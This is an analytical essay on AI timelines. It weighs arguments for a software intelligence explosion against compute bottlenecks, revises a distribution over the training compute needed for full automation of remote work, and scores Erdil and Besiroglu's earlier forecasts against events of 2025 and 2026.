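Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that below an elasticity of 1, the loop can keep accelerating only if human researchers alone could have made it do so, which they find implausible. The maximum speed-up can still be large. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates a maximum of about 30-fold for an elasticity of 0.83. With equal weights, a tenfold speed-up is possible at any elasticity above about 0.77.

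Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, the inputs grow together and the elasticity no longer matters. This argument holds only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, better algorithms don't let them run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips, because the newest models use those algorithms too.

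### The case for a fast loop

*AI 2027* depends on this loop. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, summarizes the scenario in Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, software progress with AI's help is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. AI automates coding in 2027, and about a year later it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

The best argument for this path is that AI has to automate only one occupation, AI research, to start the loop. Much of that research is coding, which AI already does well and can often check by running the program. AI companies also know this work better than any other. Lifland says that when Kokotajlo began writing the scenario, he thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps.

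A survey by Kokotajlo supports the idea that researchers could manage with fewer experiments. According to Patel, Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a thirtieth of their compute, and they said they would still make about a third of their usual progress. If their answers are right, thirty such groups sharing today's compute would make about ten times today's progress, provided they didn't duplicate one another's work. Extra research labor could therefore give a tenfold speed-up whatever the elasticity.

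Other forecasters are less confident. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a METR survey from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave it 8%. They also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

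### Why Erdil and Besiroglu doubt it

Erdil has three objections. He thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because real workplaces involve much more than writing code and interpreting results. He also argues that research needs experiments and data however much labor goes into it, and that many software gains depend on scale. These last two objections are also why he expects software progress to slow when compute growth does.

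Besiroglu gave Patel some historical evidence for the compute bottleneck. Traditional software improved by about 30% a year, close to the rate for hardware, and AI algorithms began improving faster when AI compute began growing faster. Important innovations have come mostly from companies with many chips, and several, including the Transformer, made better use of hardware.

Patel objected that compute and algorithms could have improved together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had beaten Google DeepMind with far less compute. Erdil replied that when two inputs are complements, either can be the bottleneck, so a company can have plenty of chips and waste them. This reply answers the OpenAI example, but it also means we can't tell from Besiroglu's evidence how far extra research labor could take a company that used its chips well.

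Erdil's reply to Kokotajlo's survey is stronger. A researcher who loses most of their compute can still learn from colleagues and competitors who have kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has 30 times less compute. Besiroglu said some companies give their training teams different amounts of compute and staff but haven't published the results.

Erdil calls his arguments "not very strong". If they all fail, he thinks a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. Overall, he gives a roughly 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

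These odds imply a 20% chance that all his arguments fail. Even fairly weak arguments could justify that figure, because he needs only one of them to hold. If the three were independent, each would need only a 42% chance of being right. But the second and third both depend on how much research needs compute, so they tend to fail together. That raises the chance that all three fail, so 10% looks somewhat low.

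Besiroglu thought a software-only singularity was quite likely if AGI arrives in 2027. There would have been little time to add compute by then, so software must have improved very quickly.

### How much of a researcher's job AI can do

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, the figure comes from an index for which Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

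If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company expects efficiency gains to continue while people keep control of research direction, and that it thinks a stall is unlikely.

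OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

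*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, reports an independent test from July 2026 in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, but the test is closer to real research than a benchmark with a known answer.

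*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) suggests why the engineering comes more easily. It studied agents that improve other AI models after their initial training. Letting the agents use more tokens raised scores on easier mathematics and coding tests. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy and didn't find a better one.

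Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models.

Erdil's first objection is weaker than it was in 2025. AI's share of research at Anthropic rose to a quarter within months, while AI had hardly reduced employment in other remote jobs. Some of that difference arises because AI companies are eager to use their own products. But research engineering seems easier to automate than remote work in general. Choosing good research questions and recognizing sound answers still look hard to automate.

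### Whether experiments are a bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Using this reasoning, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

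They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, and under this assumption the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements. The same companies' data therefore support either the top or the bottom row of the table above, depending on what counts as an experiment.

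The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio was off by the same factor throughout, Whitfill and Wu's results would change little, but if the true ratio changed over time, both of their estimates could be wrong.

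In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the debate is weaker than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies should randomly vary how much labor and compute each research team gets, perhaps using AI labor to save money.

*TasteVal* (October 2026) comes close to measuring this by testing how much experimental compute AI researchers can save through good judgment, with human experts as the standard. When Claude Opus 5 had to keep thinking between experiments, for up to 200,000 tokens, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. More thought may replace some experiments, but this result is far from showing that it could replace most of them.

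The objection about experiments still stands, mainly because nobody has measured the elasticity well. The objection about scale stands in part, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments supported it for only a few large gains. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available, which would end the loop however many AI researchers there were.

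### Whether the loop was strong enough in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much more productive research has to become, for each improvement in AI, to keep progress accelerating without more compute or people. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, each e-fold (2.7-fold) gain in effective compute adds about 6.5 points. They also assumed a return to research effort of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about 3-fold a year. The condition is then

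6.5 × (proportional rise in research effort per point) > 1

so each point has to raise effective research effort by about 15%.

For comparison, they used the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, while Anthropic's staff later reported a 4-fold gain from using Claude. That is about 9% per point, too little to sustain acceleration. Meeting the condition would have required a roughly 10-fold gain.

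Their conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. They cite an estimate that algorithms improve 10-fold a year when all stages of training are counted. If that figure is right and everything else stays the same, the return to research effort is about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% per point, less than the 9% they estimated. But they think the 4-fold gain is very likely too high, and a 2-fold gain would give only about 4% per point. So, as they conclude, the loop was probably too weak in mid-2026.

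It may not stay too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

*AI 2027*'s figure of a 1.5-fold speed-up by early 2026 is within the range that self-reports suggest. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With equal weights and GATE's elasticity, that would make research 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, and the 4-fold gain at Anthropic would make it 1.7 times as fast. If workers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true figures are lower.

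A strong loop could also stop early or improve only some abilities. If training needs two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, total efficiency only doubles even if AI makes that process free. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid gains are more likely in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check than in messier jobs. A software-only singularity concentrated in easily checked work might leave much remote work to people.

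### The loop through the whole economy

Erdil and Besiroglu expect progress to accelerate in a different way. As AI does more of the world's work, output rises, and people invest part of the increase in chips, factories, power and data. These make AI more capable and plentiful, which raises output again. Besiroglu told Patel that calling this an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion", because transport, farming, finance and cities changed along with engines.

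This loop avoids Erdil's compute bottleneck because compute and data grow along with research effort. But it needs a large increase in output, which AI can't provide until it does much of the economy's work. Erdil therefore thinks the loop is no reason to expect full automation of remote work much sooner.

The economic evidence so far fits that view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three.

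But a smaller version of the loop is already running inside AI companies. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and this can speed up AI without visibly affecting world output. The economy-wide loop can't start the transition, but it could shorten the second half, because it doesn't require full automation. Erdil refers only to "much of the economy", and in GATE, growth speeds up long before full automation.

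### What the 10% is worth in years

Suppose that a tenfold acceleration by 2035 would always bring full automation of remote work by the same year. Erdil's 30% chance of full automation by then would consist of 10 percentage points from worlds with the acceleration and 20 from worlds without it. Full automation would then have a 22% chance (20 in 90) in the worlds without the acceleration. If p is the chance of the acceleration, the chance of full automation by 2035 is

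p + (1 − p) × 0.22

The chance of full automation by 2035 reaches 50% when p, the probability of a software-only singularity, is about 36%. Someone who chose that value but agreed with Erdil about everything else would have a median of 2035 instead of 2045. If p is 20%, which seems easier to defend now that AI does more of the research, the chance is 38%.

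## Revising the compute distribution in light of frontier models

The running example gives each order of magnitude between 10^27 and 10^37 FLOP a 10% chance of containing the compute threshold. This even spread suits a forecaster who knows only the two bounds. But models trained with compute not far from the bottom of that range now write most of the code at one leading AI company and, under supervision, lead about a quarter of its research work. This section considers whether that evidence makes a nearby threshold more likely.

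### Failure and partial success

Nobody has automated all remote work with 10^27 FLOP, which rules out lower thresholds and pushes the median up, so the example starts there. The partial success of current models may push the median back down, if abilities like theirs are more likely to appear when the threshold is close than when it is far away.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

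The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing models like today's if the threshold is near, divided by the chance of seeing them if it is far. "Near" here means below 10^30 FLOP, within three orders of magnitude of the starting point. The flat distribution puts 30% of the probability there, so the odds that the threshold is near are 3 to 7. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 9 to 7, a probability of about 56%. Each of the three near orders of magnitude then holds about 19% instead of 10%, and the median falls from 10^32 to about 10^29.7 FLOP.

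| Likelihood ratio | Chance the threshold is below 10^30 | Median threshold | Median date, no algorithmic progress | Median threshold if 10^29 FLOP also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10^32 | 2040 to 2045 | 10^33 |
| 2 | 46% | 10^30.5 | 2030 | 10^32.5 |
| 3 | 56% | 10^29.7 | 2029 | 10^32 |
| 10 | 81% | 10^28.9 | 2028 | 10^29.9 |

A ratio of 2 is weak evidence. Seeing a coin land heads once is equally strong evidence that it is two-headed rather than fair. Yet a ratio of 2 makes the example's date 10 to 15 years earlier, because the median threshold can now be reached before compute growth slows in 2030. The effect is smaller if the largest run in 2030 uses only 2×10^29 FLOP, in which case the same ratio gives 2038 to 2042.

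The last column combines both kinds of evidence. With a ratio of 3, if developers reach 10^29 FLOP and still can't automate everything, the median returns to 10^32, where it was before counting partial success. This calculation holds the ratio fixed, but the larger models would also have new abilities, which a forecaster would have to weigh too.

### What the ratio should be

Two people who accept the same bounds can make forecasts more than a decade apart because they choose different ratios, and no experiment measures the ratio. A ratio of 1 means that today's models would be equally surprising whether full automation needed ten times more compute or a billion times more, which is hard to believe. A ratio of 10 is reasonable only if the skills that models already have are a representative sample of the skills that jobs require, which Erdil and Besiroglu deny.

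The FLOP gap offers one way to choose a likelihood ratio. GATE defines the gap as a fraction of the distance to the threshold, so in GATE itself you can't infer that distance from today's abilities. But if the gap is a fixed number of orders of magnitude and automation has just begun, the threshold can be no further away than the gap is wide. A gap of four orders of magnitude gives a 75% chance that the threshold is near, a gap of six gives 50%, and a gap of nine gives 33%, corresponding to likelihood ratios of about 7, 2.3 and 1.2. So anyone who expects AI to automate easy work long before hard work should change their forecast very little when it automates the easy work.

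In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra and colleagues left a rare record of how forecasters would weigh such evidence. Kokotajlo sketched a six-step scenario, from a better model in early 2024 to superintelligence in late 2026, and the participants gave their probability of AGI by 2027 after each step. By the fourth step, millions of people treat an AI agent as a coworker, the agent keeps learning new tasks, and researchers at AI companies are roughly twice as productive. At that point, Kokotajlo's probability had risen from 50% to 90%, Cotra's from 20% to 75%, and Erdil's from 6% to 30%, which multiplies their odds by 9, 12 and 7 respectively.

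So they nearly agreed on the ratio for evidence that strong, while their starting odds differed far more, by a factor of 16 between Kokotajlo and Erdil. They disagreed about the fifth step, in which AI does essentially all the work of building its successor. It raised Erdil's estimate from 30% to 95% but only doubled the others' odds. Erdil had assumed such an AI could run the whole company, and said he might not raise his estimate at all if it could do only the research.

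Erdil disputes how general the real models are. In a later comment on the dialogue, evidently his, he wrote that he had cut his median by only ten years because, although reasoning had improved faster than he expected, coherence over long contexts, agency and the ability to carry out plans had stayed roughly on trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who knew how ability grows with compute could judge the remaining distance better. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the broadest attempt to put ability on one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a combination of nearly 40 benchmarks. Few models take every test and the tests differ in difficulty, so the method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch gives the formula for a mathematics index that it scaled to match. The chance that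 model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defines 130 on the scale and GPT-5 defines 150. No score marks the point at which AI could do every remote job.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds about 15 points, so 14 points a year corresponds to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. This is somewhat less than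 the 1.18 in the running example when algorithms improve 3-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines fitted best, and they showed reasoning models making a one-time jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

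The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up. The cause is also less certain than it looks from the curves, because Epoch dates the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

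The speed-up may not last either. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, objects that AI companies are scaling up compute-intensive methods from very low starting points. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. Suppose it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning then roughly doubles the total compute, but another 100-fold increase multiplies the total by about 50. Gains that took little extra compute in 2025 could take as much as any other gains within a few years.

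On the other side, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia, though METR said the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Even if the faster pace continues, it is mainly evidence of how quickly developers are approaching full automation, and much weaker evidence of how much compute full automation requires.

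### Whether training compute is still the right axis

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model used to take roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and continuing the pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 150 on the ECI, against 137.6 for GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. At 15 points per order of magnitude, that gain is equivalent to a nearly sevenfold increase in effective compute.

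The comparison with Chinese models is more extreme. A comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 used 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The DeepSeek model scores 142 and Kimi K2 scores 140.6, both above GPT-4.5, though Kimi's margin is within the uncertainty of the scores. Kimi K2 isn't a reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the only explanation for these results.

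None of this shows that pretraining stopped working. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its compute predicted. Researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models than more pretraining.

Physical training FLOP is therefore a poor measure of recent progress. The largest known training run barely grew between GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and mid-2026, while the best ECI score rose by about 20 points. Effective compute can account for the difference by counting better post-training as algorithmic progress. But forecasters then have to infer effective compute partly from what models can do, which makes it harder to use compute as an independent predictor of ability.

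Counting the gains from longer reasoning at inference as extra training compute hides what each task costs. Employers may find AI too expensive to use if it passes a capability threshold only with enormous amounts of reasoning. It is better to keep inference separate, as GATE does, and estimate both whether AI can do a job and what running it would cost.

Physical compute remains useful for projecting what developers can afford. But the distribution over effective compute should taper gradually at its lower end rather than cut off sharply at 10^27, because nobody knows exactly how much effective compute has already proved insufficient.

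Another option is to measure abilities separately. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into four and adds human scores for comparison. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge, though according to the analysis this may reflect breadth of recall more than doing science. In summer 2026, models were reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If the trend stays linear, models will pass the top human groups on fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moves the dates by months or years. Even a reliable date would only be for passing tests, and nobody has established which test scores are enough for a job.

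### One new ability for every three orders of magnitude

Besiroglu's rule, from April 2025, counts large abilities instead of using benchmark scores. He thought three might be missing: staying coherent over long stretches, acting independently, and handling images and sound. In the running example, those three would put the threshold near 10^36 FLOP.

Since then, the rule has been tested over only a small increase in compute. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 used similar amounts of training compute, so the largest known run hardly grew between early 2025 and mid-2026. If undisclosed runs kept to the trend of 5-fold growth per year, the largest had grown by about one order of magnitude by late 2026. The best ECI score rose 15 points between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which implies a similar increase in effective compute.

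Whether any of the three abilities arrived in that time depends on the standard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, a task Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. But Besiroglu told Patel he wanted to see long tasks done "very broadly", outside particular software environments. By that standard, coherence has arrived for some programming but not for remote work in general.

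The table shows how much the counting matters. It gives the chance of each result over one order of magnitude if new abilities arrive at random, at an average rate of either one per three orders of magnitude, as Besiroglu proposed, or one per order of magnitude.

| New abilities since April 2025 | One per three orders | One per order | Evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | the slower rate, 1.9 to 1 |
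| At least one | 28% | 63% | the faster rate, 2.2 to 1 |
| At least two | 4% | 26% | the faster rate, 5.9 to 1 |

At the faster rate, the three missing abilities would put the threshold near 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^36. The record so far doesn't show which rate is right, because there is a little support both for the view that no ability has arrived and for the view that one has. If two abilities clearly arrived within the next order of magnitude of compute, that would be much harder to reconcile with the slower rate.

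### Why Erdil and Besiroglu keep the distribution broad

People have drawn the wrong conclusions from impressive systems before. Besiroglu told Patel that someone could have called AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, a small AGI that only needed text and context. AlphaZero learned to play without human examples, but Erdil said that researchers who tried the approach on mathematics and other fields had little success.

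Besiroglu and Erdil also think people read too much into tests. People who do well at programming contests are usually good engineers, but the link is weaker for AI. Besiroglu noted that the best model at contest problems in early 2025 wasn't the best at helping programmers. Tests also need compact tasks with clear scores, and Erdil said AI research rarely looks like that. If developers train hardest on what computers can check, models would score well whether the threshold was near or far, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

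Erdil goes further and argues that AI may already have the abilities that set humans apart from other animals. He thinks animals have many of the abilities a worker needs, such as skilled movement and pursuing long-term goals, and that adding those to current AI might be enough for AGI. On this view, AI's performance in mathematics and coding is weak evidence of how far it is from AGI.

These arguments justify a ratio well below 10, but not a ratio of 1. One family of models now handles language, code, mathematics and computer screens, whereas AlphaZero only played board games. Patel added that nobody would ever have paid AlphaZero's owners $100 billion. Erdil answered that people pay trillions for oil and it doesn't transform the economy. That's true, but oil doesn't keep becoming useful for new kinds of work. A ratio of 2 or 3 seems reasonable and puts the example's median between 10^29.7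 and 10^30.5 FLOP. In 2023 Erdil did not expect 10^30 FLOP to be enough for AI that could replace people at most or all tasks, but with a ratio above 2.3, the example gives a probability above 50% that it is enough.

### What would count against a broad distribution

Critics can fairly say that a broad distribution is hard to prove wrong. Its median rises each time a frontier model falls short of full automation, and if AI gains impressive abilities, the forecaster can say that full automation requires harder ones.

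The distribution can be partly tested. It gives a 70% chance that 10^30 FLOP won't be enough if the ratio is 1, compared with 19% if the ratio is 10. Learning that 10^30 FLOP isn't enough would therefore favor the broad distribution (ratio of 1) by 3.7 to 1, while learning that it is enough would favor the narrower one (ratio of 10) by 2.7 to 1. Neither result would be decisive, and both would come too late to be much use.

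The deeper problem is that a distribution for the threshold alone doesn't imply anything about what AI should be able to do before reaching it. Forecasters have to add those predictions themselves, and update their timelines whether or not the predictions come true. In a later comment on the 2023 dialogue, a commenter who was evidently Cotra wrote that she had expected AI assistants to be able to book flights and do the shopping before AI could do hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. She reasoned that since useful assistants in 2024 would have been evidence for a short timeline, their absence had to be at least some evidence for a longer one.

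Erdil and Besiroglu have named several observations that would change their minds. In 2023, Erdil said he would move substantially toward a shorter timeline if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of practice. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his view substantially if AI could finish an arbitrary new game released after its training data ended, with no guides to learn from. Revenue of $100 billion a year at OpenAI wouldn't change his view much, since he already gave it about a 40% chance, but $500 billion would.

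Faster progress on work that computers can't easily check would also count against a broad distribution, because developers' choice of training tasks couldn't explain it. If developers reach 10^29 FLOP and AI is still much better at code and mathematics than at unfamiliar games or months-long office projects, that would support Erdil and Besiroglu, and the ratio should go back toward 1.

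## Scoring the forecasts against events of 2025 and 2026

Erdil and Besiroglu have also made predictions for dates much earlier than 2045, and several can now be checked. The table includes two remarks that weren't forecasts, one about what AI could not yet do and one about a result that would change Besiroglu's mind.

| Stated | Who | Prediction or remark | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
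| November 2023 | Erdil | AI "maybe" wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years | Two AI systems reached gold level in July 2025 | Three times too slow |
| November 2023 | Erdil | In ten years, single AI labs might earn about $30 billion a year | Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | More than three times too slow |
| November 2023 | Erdil | "AGI" loses meaning as its definitions come apart | In September 2026 people disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI | Right |
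| April 2025 | Erdil | AI can probably book a flight by the end of 2025 | Agents on sale could do it under supervision | Probably right |
| April 2025 | Erdil | No reasoning model has had an interesting mathematical idea | OpenAI published hundreds of new results in October 2026 | Probably out of date |
| April 2025 | Besiroglu | Finishing an unfamiliar new game would change his view substantially | AI learned to play small unfamiliar puzzle games in 2026 | Partly met |
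| April 2025 | Besiroglu | 40% chance that OpenAI earns $100 billion a year; $500 billion would be a large surprise | About $50 billion, annualized, in November 2026 | Open, with no deadline |

### Erdil's two misses

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Erdil had guessed 20 months earlier that this would take five years.

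In March 2025, in the conversation recorded by Erdil and Barnett, he had already said he had been too pessimistic about both mathematics and revenue. But his revised forecasts were still too late. He thought he had overestimated the wait for olympiad gold by about a factor of two, which would put it in the spring of 2026. He remembered predicting lab revenue of "$30 or $100 billion" and by then expected it in 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic passed $30 billion in 2026.

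Erdil cares much more about the revenue miss, because he considers revenue the more objective measure. He also had a reason to expect fast progress in mathematics without fast progress elsewhere. In chess, computers needed about five orders of magnitude more computation to go from an ordinary club player's level to a world champion's. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so evolution can't have done much to optimize people for chess. He argued that it should therefore be easier for AI to match people at skills where they vary widely, like chess, than at skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects, which is Moravec's paradox.

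The argument is a fair reason to discount the olympiad result, but not the error in the revenue forecast. Revenue is the measure Erdil trusts most, and he twice predicted that it would grow more slowly than it did.

However, the record so far is biased against Erdil, because a prediction that something will take five or ten years can be scored after three only if it happens early, which proves the prediction wrong. He also expected that in 2033 the AI industry would look like the technology industry of 2023, valuable without having transformed the economy, and nobody can check that yet.

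### Booking flights

Patel asked how much it would change Erdil's mind if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil expected this by the end of 2025 and said it would hardly matter, since even travel agents spend little of their time on bookings. He didn't say how reliable the AI had to be, so the prediction is hard to score strictly. Agents were still unreliable at computer work well after his deadline. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, according to OpenAI's own figure.

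Patel thought other computer work was made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything people do is likewise made up of simple movements, and that the hard part is putting them together.

### New mathematics

Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept of even slight interest to a mathematician. He would have counted even a small link between two fields, suitable for a magazine's puzzle page. Patel objected that reasoning models had existed for only six months. Besiroglu answered that they had already written far more about mathematics than any person could in that time.

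AI has since become much better at solving hard problems. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished math problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected set, and it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI. The two scores aren't fully comparable because Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

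These problems have known answers, so they don't test what Erdil asked for. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is more relevant. It contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, including work on the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, both central subjects in modern mathematics. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors.

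Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the idea behind it is new or useful. If even a modest share of the manuscripts hold up, at least one probably meets Erdil's low standard. Besiroglu's higher standard was a new way of thinking about a problem that leads to further discoveries, and mathematicians usually need years to recognize one.

### Unfamiliar games

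The closest test of Besiroglu's condition is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a system into small puzzle games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The best AI score was 0.5% at release, 30% in July and 62.7% in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different software connecting it to the games. That software used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models.

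These puzzle games are much shorter than the commercial games Besiroglu had in mind, and the model may have practiced on similar ones. When Kokotajlo included game playing in his 2023 scenario, another participant in the discussion that Cotra and colleagues published replied that someone with Erdil's views should ask whether the AI had trained on many similar games. The same question applies to a score that rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. Even so, this result should worry Erdil and Besiroglu more than any other since 2025, because both had named learning new games as the kind of ability that would change their minds.

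### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In a 2025 comment on the dialogue, Kokotajlo recalled that the horizon was about 40 minutes and doubled every 200 days. At that rate it would have reached an eight-hour working day in about two years. He allowed four years for AI to do a day's research or coding as well as a professional.

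The horizon grew much faster than that. In METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, it rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to 20%. It later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

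Cotra was also surprised by how fast AI improved. In late 2023 and early 2024 she funded several tests of AI agents on tasks that took experts from 15 minutes to a few hours, and she expected AI to master them during 2026. By early 2025 she thought progress was almost twice as fast as she had expected, and she shortened her timeline. Another commenter disputed part of her evidence, noting that on one security test the models still failed almost every task that had taken people more than 40 minutes. A third replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so ordinary specialists would need much longer.

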